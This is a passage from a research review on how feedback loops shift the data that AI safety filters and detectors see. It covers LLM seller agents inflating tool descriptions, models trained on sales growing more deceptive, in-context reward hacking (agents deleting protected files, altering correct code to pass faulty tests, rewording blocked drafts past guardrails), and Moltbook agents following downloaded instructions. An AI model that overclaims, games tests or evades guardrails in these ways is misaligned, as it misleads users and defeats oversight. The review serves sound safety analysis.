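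They used two separate measures of inflated claims. Let K_t be the set of fields that the description of tool t promises, E_t the fields in the output record that its seller saw, and D_t the fields that the tool really returned for at least half of the targets. For n tools, the averages per description are:

unsupported claims: u = (1/n) Σ_t |K_t \ E_t|

overclaimed fields: o = (1/n) Σ_t |K_t \ D_t|

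The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose a seller's record shows a rating, but the tool returns ratings for only 10 of the 30 products. If the seller promises ratings in the description, that promise is overclaimed but supported, because the seller had evidence for it. If the record lacks a brand name but the tool returns one for 20 products, a promise of brand names is unsupported but not overclaimed. Tang and colleagues treat u as a measure of honesty and o as a measure of accuracy.

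The honesty measure is a little rough. One record can lack a field that the tool returns for other products. The sellers of two tools saw only an empty record or an error message, so every field they promised counted as unsupported. This can't explain the differences between models, because all five received the same records.

In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up promising more fields than the vendors' originals, a growth the researchers call toolflation. Under every model, the descriptions included overclaimed fields, which the tools mostly failed to return. Toolflation stayed mild under four of the five models, with overclaimed fields on Amazon rising from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6. Under the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, they rose to 5.6, and about half of the fields a description promised were missing from the record its seller had seen. Gemini 3.8 Flash also counted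 the fields, but a second judge from another company agreed with it on at least 97% of randomly sampled decisions.

| Seller model | Share of choices going to the best Amazon tool | Share going to the best Instagram tool | Buyer success, Amazon | Buyer success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' own descriptions) | 63% | 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
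| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% | 83–94% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% | 26–34% | 40% |

The ranges cover both buyer agents and all repeated runs, averaged over the last five rounds. Under the first four models, buyers' success rates did not fall and often rose, because descriptions that name specific fields helped buyers match tools to questions. The best tool could still lose much of its business to other capable tools. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' average success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely above random choice, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

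#### Why copied descriptions lead to random choices

Sellers in this market know which tool won the last round and can read its description, so copying it is the obvious move, as it was for the students in the ranking contests. The Gemini sellers copied so much that in one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence. The average word overlap between two descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean identical vocabularies.

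Once ten descriptions advertise the same fields, reading them no longer helps a buyer choose. The buyer must still pick one, and LLMs tend to favour certain positions in a list. In the four markets with Gemini sellers, buyers took the first tool in the list for 61–79% of questions, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. The order was shuffled for every question, so always taking the first tool is equivalent to choosing at random, which succeeds 28% of the time on Amazon.

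Buyers also chose tools that could not answer their questions. One Amazon tool was a database of sellers' contact details, which could answer none of the 360 questions. With Claude Code as the buyer and Gemini as the seller, the tool was never chosen while Gemini described it accurately. In round 4 Gemini presented it as a product scraper and it was chosen 10 times, rising to 40 in round 12. Twice Gemini went back to describing a contact database, and both times the tool's choices fell to zero until Gemini copied the product scrapers again. With the same buyer, the other four seller models still described the tool accurately at the end, and it had no customers.

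Economists explain such inflated claims as cheap talk, meaning claims that sellers can make freely and nobody can check. A seller who wants to be chosen regardless of product quality has every reason to make them. Tang and colleagues point out that the theory predicts inflated claims from all sellers, so it doesn't explain why four of the five models made milder ones. The difference seems to come from the models' default behaviour, which an instruction can change. The researchers reran the Amazon market for ten rounds and added a sentence to the prompt telling sellers to describe only what their tools return. Average buyer success over rounds 5 to 9 was 94% with that sentence and 41% without it. When the prompt instead stressed that revenue depended entirely on being selected, success was 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers made mild claims under all three prompts.

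This is encouraging for vendors who want honest listings, but it does little to protect a marketplace, because vendors write their agents' instructions and honest vendors lose sales. Tang and colleagues therefore propose testing models as sellers before releasing them.

#### What the market leaves out

The researchers designed the experiment so that any change in buyers' choices had to come from the descriptions. All tools cost the same, and buyers saw no vendor names, usage counts or reviews. Each session ended after the first choice, so buyers could not learn that a tool had failed and avoid it next time. On a real marketplace, a contact database falsely described as a product scraper would soon receive complaints. Ratings would probably influence agents too. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, an extra 0.1 stars raised a 10% chance of selection to between 15% and 20%.

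The fall to 30% is therefore best read as what happens when descriptions are the only evidence. Real markets come close to this for new tools, which have no reviews yet, and for questions whose answers the buyer can't check. Reputation isn't independent evidence either, because usage counts record earlier choices. A tool that won its first customers by copying could keep attracting more, as lamp A did. Real markets would also mix sellers running on different models, whereas each of these markets had ten copies of one model. Nobody knows how many inflating sellers it takes to push the others into copying them.

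A filter that reads only descriptions fails under severe toolflation. If six tools use the same sentence and it is true of only one, the filter must treat all six the same way. Retraining makes this worse. If staff label the five copies as false and the original as true, the filter learns that the wording is false five times out of six and blocks the accurately described tool with the rest. The filter needs evidence about the product, but it can still check one listing at a time. The measure u uses such evidence, comparing each description with an output record. In every market with Gemini sellers, u rose above the highest level in any mild market within three rewrites, and no later than the round in which buyer success first fell sharply. A platform sees its tools run, so it could make the same comparison. It could also change its rules to show buyers what each tool delivers.

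### Models trained to win customers

The sellers in Toolflation adapted by reading the market, without their models being retrained. A company could also train its model on sales. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 Amazon products, the model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election candidates and simulated voters, and with news stories and simulated social media users.

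With the second method, Llama beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the election task, it won about 55% of contests, and disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% of its campaign statements. The largest rise was on social media, where Qwen won 57.5% of contests and disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. These increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

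The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.3% to 2.6%, but the two figures come from different training methods. Success and deception also rose together less consistently than a reader would expect from the title. With the first method, Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while its sales barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. Training on what an audience prefers often made these models less honest, but the size of the sales gain does not predict how much less honest they became. The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

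A change this small would be hard to detect with a filter that checks one pitch at a time. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5% of honest pitches. Among 1,000 pitches, it would raise about 49 false alarms both before and after training, while the number of deceptive pitches would rise from 23 to 26. The filter would also miss the silicone case unless it had the product data, because nothing in the pitch itself is suspicious. Even a small rise can matter, because a company may use one trained model for every product it sells.

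### When the platform sells the top position

Toolflation shuffled its lists, so the buyers' position bias produced random choices. A real platform decides the order and can charge for placement. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market with one platform, six sellers of different quality and an agent that buys for consumers. The platform chose how much weight to give quality versus sellers' bids when ranking products, and also controlled badges and decoy products. The sellers chose how much to bid and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. Both sides learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating with each other.

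Affonso compared consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, under four conditions. Surplus was 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't manipulate. From that baseline, it fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, and fell by 37.1% when both learned. The last fall is more than twice the 17.4% predicted by adding the two separate effects. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, because firms at different levels of the market exploit the same weakness without any agreement.

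Ranking by quality explains the rise in the condition where only sellers learned. It puts the best products in the top positions, where persuasive wording works best in this model. Their sellers also earn more per sale, so they have more reason to invest in wording. Optimised descriptions then steer the agent towards good products. When the platform ranks only by bids, sellers of poor products can buy the same positions, and the same wording works for them.

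Affonso also held the ranking rule fixed and let only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7–9% at every tested bid weight from 0 to 0.67, but cut it by 69% at a weight of 1, where quality does not affect the ranking. The paper describes this as a switch with no middle ground, but the simulation tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm could also build up gradually somewhere in that range.

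The buyer in this simulation is a formula. It scores each product as

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and chooses higher scores more often, in proportion to e^U. The first position adds 1.30 to the bias term compared with a position in the middle of the list, which makes a product about 3.7 times as likely to be chosen. Quality and price together separate the best product from the worst by only 0.054, which makes the best one about 5% more likely to be chosen. The paper presents the dominance of position bias as a finding that emerged from the simulation, but numbers like these make it hard to avoid. Affonso derived the position effects partly from the mock-shop experiment of Allouah and colleagues. If newer agents care less about position, the harm should shrink. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the extra harm from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage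 points to 0.7.

The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real shop, but the mechanism can operate wherever a buyer agent has a position bias and the platform sells positions. A listing filter would not catch it, because no listing has to contain a false statement and the same description can help consumers under one ranking rule and harm them under another. Before retraining the filter on sellers' text in response to more complaints about poor products, a safety team should check whether the platform has recently given bids more weight in its ranking.

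## How attackers and missing labels change cyber-defence data

Attackers on a computer network are trying to get past the detector, whereas marketplace sellers mostly want to rank higher, and any harm they do to the filter is a side effect. An intrusion detector examines network traffic and raises an alert when a connection looks like an attack. Two feedback loops change its data. Attackers drop the methods it catches and keep the ones that get through, and analysts mainly investigate and label the traffic it flags. As a result, the methods that attackers keep are mostly missing from the next training set.

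### Detection as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the first loop as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and knew of no earlier systematic treatment. Learning methods for changing data already existed, but they treated the change as something that happens over time, whatever the classifier does. The researchers studied a spam filter that uses naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word:

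score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ_i log [P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | honest)]

Here x_i records whether word i appears in email x, and the filter blocks any email whose score exceeds a threshold. If an email scores 3 points above the threshold, and adding a word that is common in honest mail lowers the score by 1.5, two such words get the email through. In the game, each change reduces the spammer's payoff. The spammer chooses the changes that get the email through with the smallest reduction, but makes none if that reduction exceeds the value of a delivered email. The filter's designers can do the same calculation to work out which emails a spammer would alter and how, then recompute the probability that an email in its altered form is spam.

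The researchers tested this on 2,412 honest emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list, letting the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam email. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. The filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter designed to account for changes missed 164.

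These results generously assume that the spammer knows the filter's parameters, that the filter's designers know the spammer's costs, and that the original training data contain no manipulated emails. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge and showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to evade them.

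Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the filter play repeatedly. When the spammer could add words, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer first adds one set of honest-sounding words. These become common in spam, so a retrained model stops treating them as signs of honest mail, and the spammer switches to a second set. The first set then disappears from spam and becomes useful again.

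### Labels only for what the detector caught

Dalvi and colleagues knew the true label of every email, but a security team does not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of type A attacks and 20% of type B, and attackers launch 500 of each. It catches 400 type A attacks and 100 of type B, so its recall, the share of all attacks it catches, is 50%. Analysts investigate the alerts and label those 500 attacks. Attackers then notice which type gets through more often and switch to launching 300 of type A and 700 of type B.

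| | Attacks launched (A / B) | Attacks caught and labelled (A / B) | True recall | Recall measured on labelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 500 / 500 | 400 / 100 | 50% | 100% |
| After the move | 300 / 700 | 240 / 140 | 38% | 100% |

The detector's score on labelled attacks stays at 100% because the labelled attacks, like the marketplace's reviewed listings, include no misses. The number of confirmed attacks falls from 500 to 380, which a manager could mistake for a drop in attacks. Type B's share of the labels rises from 20% to 37%, which hints at the change but still understates its true share of 70%. A team that knew the two catch rates could divide 240 by 0.8 and 140 by 0.2 to recover the real number of attacks of each type. To learn those rates, it would have to check some traffic that the detector did not flag or run test attacks.

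Retraining can make the problem worse. If the team assumes that unflagged traffic is harmless, the first training set has 100 type B attacks labelled as attacks and 400 as harmless. A model that can't tell these two groups apart will learn that type B traffic is usually harmless and may stop flagging it. If it does but still catches 80% of type A attacks, recall after the attackers' move is 24%. The new labels then contain no type B attacks, so the team couldn't use them to find the mistake.

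### Why retraining stays a step behind

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes drift in attack detection as "permanent, partly adversarial". Attackers adopt new tools as they become available and change tactics because security teams track them. Legitimate users also keep changing their behaviour. A team that waits to measure a shift before retraining will always be late, because the attacker chooses when to change.

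Michel and colleagues propose choosing stable features before training a detector. An attacker can disguise traffic only in ways that leave the attack working. Someone scanning a network has to contact many machines, whatever the individual packets look like, so the pattern of connections should change less than the packets do. On recorded traffic, features chosen for stability scored 0.60 on a measure of retained performance at the last test interval, compared with 0.38 for basic traffic features. The attackers in a recording can't react to a new detector, so this test doesn't measure how the features would fare against attackers who know which ones the detector uses.

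Changes in harmless traffic cause the opposite error, false alarms. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) note that even subtle shifts in normal traffic often cause a sharp rise in these alarms. They consider labelling by hand too expensive at the scale of network traffic. Their system, DriftXpert, groups past traffic into clusters, checks whether new traffic falls outside them, and updates the detector if enough of it does. Their threat model excludes adversarial drift but includes attackers who imitate harmless changes. An alarm that works without labels can detect that traffic has changed, but not whether the cause is a new office application or a new attack.

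### A learning attacker and a learning defender

Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers and defenders who both learn in *Adapting Under Fire*. They describe a financial firm whose detector misses a wave of disguised packets. Hours later, analysts investigate a spike in failed transactions and label some of the earlier packets as malicious. The team must then decide how to update the detector with few labels and little time.

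In the simulation, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on 120 batches of recorded traffic. The attacker learned to alter malicious packets so that they still worked but the classifier called them harmless. The defender learned to choose among four ways to update the classifier:

- label a small random sample
- label the packets about which the classifier is least certain
- train on a mix of typical and unusual packets, to preserve older knowledge
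- treat the classifier's own confident verdicts as labels

The defender's reward rose with test accuracy and fell with the amount of data it used. In one test on a new dataset, accuracy started at 62–65% and reached 87–92%, depending on the defender's learning algorithm. The paper's headline result is a 30% gain after two or three updates with 25–30 samples each. If that means percentage points, it matches the largest gain these figures allow.

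The gain was less consistent when the attacker learned to evade the updated classifier. The researchers tried three learning algorithms for the attacker (SAC, DDPG and PPO) on two datasets. For the second dataset, they report balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Dataset | Attacker's algorithm | Original classifier, before → after attack | Updated classifier, before → after renewed attack |
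|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017 | SAC | 97% → 64% | 92% → 78% |
| CICIDS-2017 | DDPG | 98% → 64% | 94% → 78% |
| CICIDS-2017 | PPO | 96% → 69% | 96% → 76% |
| ACI-IoT | SAC | 98% → 68% | 86% → 68% |
| ACI-IoT | DDPG | 95% → 70% | 80% → 66% |
| ACI-IoT | PPO | 93% → 70% | 86% → 68% |

On CICIDS-2017, updating made the classifier 6 to 14 points more accurate under attack. On ACI-IoT, which records a home network of connected devices, updating did not improve accuracy under renewed attack, and the updated classifier was 8 to 15 points less accurate before that attack than the original.

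The comparison of update methods is probably more useful than the size of the gain. Training on the classifier's own predictions gave by far the lowest average reward, −4.7, while the two methods that obtained a few labels each averaged about 0.2. Random samples of as few as 20 packets worked surprisingly well. Choosing uncertain packets can fail when the classifier is confident but wrong, because too few packets are then selected. A detector that confidently classifies type B attacks as harmless would have this problem, but a random sample could still include some of them.

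The simulation leaves out the delay the researchers describe, because the defender receives the altered packets on its next turn. Its reward also depends on test accuracy, which a real team can't calculate without labels for the attacks it missed. The attacker can only make a fixed set of packet changes and can't switch to another kind of attack or give up.

### AI-found flaws and the defenders' queue

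Defenders also have to decide which software flaws to fix first, and AI has made the list much longer. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total of publicly recorded flaws, each given a CVE number, passed 100,000 in mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. Forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, also point to changes in how organisations report flaws, according to *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026). By mid-year, the number of flaws was running more than 46% above their original forecast.

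The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, 14 (1.3%) had evidence of exploitation. A steady share still means more work for defenders as the number of flaws grows. At 1.4%, doubling a queue from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 raises the number of exploited ones from 700 to 1,400, and defenders have to find them among twice as many others. The share also depends on selective labels, because a flaw counts as exploited only once someone has found the evidence.

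The public record of flaws has also become more selective. Since April 2026, NIST has added detail only to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software used by the federal government and flaws in critical software, according to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything*. A model trained on these records to predict exploitation could learn to treat a detailed entry as a sign of danger, even though NIST sometimes added the detail because attackers had already exploited the flaw. The model would do well on old entries but poorly on new flaws, which are the ones defenders need to rank.

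Defenders also commonly use public exploit code to judge which flaws matter, and AI has made this signal noisier. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. The most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a repository is that it contains no exploit code. A system that ranked flaws by counting repositories would therefore move the most publicised flaws up the queue, whether or not anyone could exploit them.

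### What AI did to bug bounties

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written reports in 2025 that they tried to filter them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banning reporters didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts the next day. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

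By April, junk reports had almost disappeared (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July. They expected a flood when they reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, and one described a real vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026*).

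The workload also changed what counts as a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. But they had recently raised the threshold for the lowest severity level, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from April. A classifier trained on curl's earlier verdicts would apply a standard that the maintainers have abandoned. Fixes also attract more reports, because whenever the project announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

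Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October, Google suspended product vulnerability reports to its open-source programme, saying that automated submissions were increasing and that the vast majority were invalid. Google expects to give an update in early 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

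### Separating a response from better tools

Only some of these changes are responses to defenders. Reporters who concealed their use of AI were clearly responding to curl's form, because they had little reason to hide it before. The improvement in curl's reports is harder to explain. It followed the end of the bounty, which may have driven away people who were only after money. However, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were a large part of the cause. Google's programme, which paid up to $31,337 per flaw, was still receiving mostly invalid automated reports in October. The contrast fits the idea that payment attracts bad reports, but the two programmes differ in many other ways.

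The same ambiguity affects attacks. If a new tool made both types of attack easier, attackers might launch 1,000 of each instead of 500. Recall would stay at 50%, but the number of missed attacks would double. A tool that made only type B easier could produce the same shift as before, to 300 type A and 700 type B attacks, even if no attacker had noticed the detector. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, the tool changes P_t and evasion changes D(θ), so retraining should bring a lasting improvement only if the tool caused the shift.

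Public statistics can't show whether one type of attack is rising because of a new tool or because attackers have found a gap in a particular detector. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Neither finding covers how attackers respond to a particular detector. A team that sees type B attacks rising can get better evidence from organisations that use different detectors. If type B is rising there too, a new tool is the more likely cause. If it is rising only on networks that use the team's own detector, attackers have probably found a gap in that detector.

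## How the outputs of LLM agents become inputs to other systems

LLM agents can change the data a safety system receives even when nobody is trying to evade the system, because they act on what they read and leave text for others to read. This happens on three timescales. Within a task, an agent's action changes the feedback it reads a moment later. Over hours or days, one agent writes text that another retrieves from a shared page, a memory file or a tool. Over months or years, developers train new models on what older models wrote. None of the studies below measured what reaches a guardrail, so their implications for guardrails are inferences.

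### Within a task

Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a popular post about a lamp. The agent publishes a draft, reads the reactions and writes another. Sharper jokes get more replies, so by the tenth draft the agent is insulting people who own other lamps, even though nobody has attacked or retrained it.

An LLM that pursues a measurable goal through repeated feedback can cause harm along the way, even though its parameters don't change. Pan and colleagues identified this problem, called in-context reward hacking, in 2024, according to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to raise engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In another of their tests, an agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

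At step t, the agent reads an observation and takes an action, which changes its surroundings and therefore the next observation. Let u be the user's instruction and τ_t the record of all actions and observations so far. If R_h scores how helpful that record is and R_s how safe it is, in-context reward hacking means that

R_h(u, τ_t) > R_h(u, τ_1) but R_s(u, τ_t) < R_s(u, τ_1)

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Random variation would produce a rising trend in about half of the runs, so the excess is small for GPT-3.5 and large for Llama. In the GPT-4 runs, another LLM scored engagement, so no real audience rewarded the toxicity. On simulated tasks with tools, the four models behaved unsafely in 22–33% of cases. In one example, an agent told to delete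 a list of tasks tried to remove the protection on one task so that it could delete it too.

The researchers also tried a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It hardly helped GPT-4 on the tweet task, where toxicity rose in 74% of runs. On the tool tasks, it cut GPT-4's unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%, but the agent's helpfulness score fell from 7.6 to 4.2. Their own method has the model list safety constraints before it starts, then generates and compares several candidate outputs. With this method, toxicity rose in 37% of GPT-4's runs.

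These four models are old, but *COBALT* (2026) reports considerable in-context reward hacking in even the latest LLMs when they write code and receive faulty test results. The models sometimes changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, when they should have left the program alone.

Later drafts are a different kind of input from first drafts, so engineers who test a guardrail on first drafts will underestimate how many borderline cases it has to judge in use. Repeated attempts also weaken the guardrail. Suppose it catches 95% of toxic drafts, and the agent writes a new one whenever it learns that the last was blocked. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real drafts are not independent, and an agent that reads why a draft was blocked can reword it to get it through, which would raise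 the figure. The agent would then be evading the guardrail much as the scammers evaded the phrase filter, but without intending to.

### Between components of one system

An agent's actions can also change the data of systems that never read its text. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a phone network. An agent retrieves a runbook, a written procedure for operators, and follows it to change the network's configuration. The change alters the telemetry, the stream of measurements that the network reports. Engineers train an anomaly detector on the new telemetry and deploy it. The detector's explanations influence which documents another agent cites when it diagnoses faults, and those citations enter the document store from which agents retrieve their next runbook.

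If the network's performance later drops, the engineers have to decide whether to withdraw the runbook, the detector or something else. Darbari and colleagues call such a shift endogenous drift. Lee and Zrnic's distribution map D(θ) describes the data produced by one deployed model, but here the distribution depends on several components, including document stores, tools, models and policies, each of which can change the data the others receive.

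Monitoring each component separately may not identify the cause. Suppose one monitor covers the telemetry and another covers the document store. If the runbook is bad, both monitors raise an alarm half of the time, and neither does the other half. If the detector is bad, there is always exactly one alarm, equally likely to come from either monitor. Each monitor raises an alarm half of the time in both cases, so an engineer can tell the causes apart only by checking whether the alarms coincide.

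This example proves that the problem is possible, not that it is common. The phone network is likewise an illustration and not a record of a real failure. Darbari and colleagues, most of whom work at Nokia, propose public benchmarks to find out whether joint monitoring does better in practice. They also define a check that a team could run now. After component i changes, the team repeats the evaluation of component j, whose own version p_j has not changed, and requires that

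|eval_j(p_j after i's change) − eval_j(p_j before it)| < ε_j

where ε_j is the largest difference the team will accept.

Component j can be a guardrail. If engineers rebuild the document index, the guardrail screens different passages even though no user or attacker has done anything new. A jump in blocked passages could then come from the index, and a team that assumed an attack would tighten the wrong component. The guardrail also affects what agents cite. Once it blocks a runbook, agents stop citing that runbook, which creates another case of selective labels.

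*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which some coding agents adopted a cheating strategy from code and memory that another agent had shared.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, the agents-only forum on which Li, Han and Zhang tested recommenders. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments there from about 185,000 active agents.

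Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and carries out tasks there. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill, a text file that tells the agent how to do something new. The skill adds a step to the agent's heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. At that step, the agent downloads instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, which may involve reading the feed, commenting or posting. Moltbook therefore supplies both the text its agents read and some of the instructions they follow. OpenClaw agents can also open local files, install more skills and run commands, so a harmful post can have effects outside the forum.

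#### How much of the content is harmful

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days. It reports that 28.7% of posts touch on safety-related themes, a broad group that includes security, consciousness, AI alignment and ethics. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used an LLM to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and judged 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious.

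The two percentages measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted posts by topic, so their figure includes a post warning other agents about stolen passwords. 10a Labs counted harmful posts, so its figure would leave out that warning but include a post that insults another agent's poetry. Neither set of posts contains the other, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless.

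| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts on safety-related themes | 28.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts and comments that match an attack pattern | About 4% |
| 10a Labs | Posts an LLM judged toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Posts and comments most similar to labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious examples | 27.6% |

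Even the studies that counted harm found different rates. Manipulative posts account for 12.88 of the 18.28 percentage points in 10a Labs' figure, and the researchers warn that this category may be overcounted because the LLM and human reviewers disagreed most often there. Only 1.48% of posts were malicious, a category that a cybersecurity expert reviewed and that covers things like scams, attempts to steal passwords and destructive commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 7.2% of posts and comments as malicious, using nearly the same categories but a different classifier and a longer period. Bursts of spam can also shift these shares. 10a Labs recorded about 5,000 posts in one minute, or 2% of its dataset.

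Zhang and colleagues also found that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal posts, based on average scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of 309.3 and 51.3. Attack posts received only 2.1 times as many comments. The sixfold difference depends heavily on four posts that the researchers class as attacks, which scored between 585,886 and 730,718. Even if all 15,915 attacks the detector found were posts, the average without those four would be at most 136, or 2.6 times the normal average. The scores also may not reflect real interest, since another post in the dataset published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

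Suppose an OpenClaw agent reads 20 posts every half hour, or 960 a day. If 1.48% are malicious, about 14 malicious posts a day reach its guardrail, and a guardrail that catches 95% of them lets through about five a week. If the feed favours posts with high scores and attackers can fake votes, the agent will see more malicious posts. False alarms are also likely, because many posts that mention a safety theme aren't malicious. If the two studies' figures applied to the same 1,000 posts, 287 would mention a safety theme and 15 would be malicious. A guardrail that blocked every post on these themes would stop at least 272 posts that aren't malicious, including warnings that quote an attack to describe it.

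An agent can also lose track of where text came from. It may summarise a post in its memory file and read the summary a week later as its own note. If the summary repeats an instruction from the post, a guardrail that screens memory less strictly than web pages would apply the weaker check to a stranger's instruction.

#### What happened when the rules changed

Because the agents download their instructions, the operator can change their behaviour quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each, usually over seven days. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell immediately from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, a new version of the checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been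 a while", and daily posts fell by 48%.

A filter on cryptocurrency promotion also appeared to have an immediate effect, but total posting fell sharply in the same week. The filter was a written instruction in the skill file, in place on 14 February, for agents not to post such material in the main community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, while the share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If total posting had stayed constant, that change in share would have meant 12% fewer cryptocurrency posts.

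The share had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, when Moltbook introduced a puzzle for agents to solve before posting and loosened its rules on following other agents. It rebounded to 53.1% the following week. Because Moltbook made both changes on the same day, we can't separate their effects. An earlier limit of 100 comments a day had no visible effect, perhaps because a rush of new agents hid it.

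Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and mild advice doesn't. Their evidence fits a slightly different rule at least as well: agents follow their checklist. The largest fall in posting coincided with a line advising agents not to post needlessly. None of the changes had a comparison group, and traffic on a young platform changes for many reasons.

For a guardrail, the speed of the change matters more than the size of any one effect. Human users take time to notice a new rule, but thousands of agents can receive the same edited file within half an hour. The operator knows when the file changed if the guardrail belongs to Moltbook, but for a guardrail that protects one owner's agent, the shift is exogenous and comes without warning.

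#### Whether the agents influence one another

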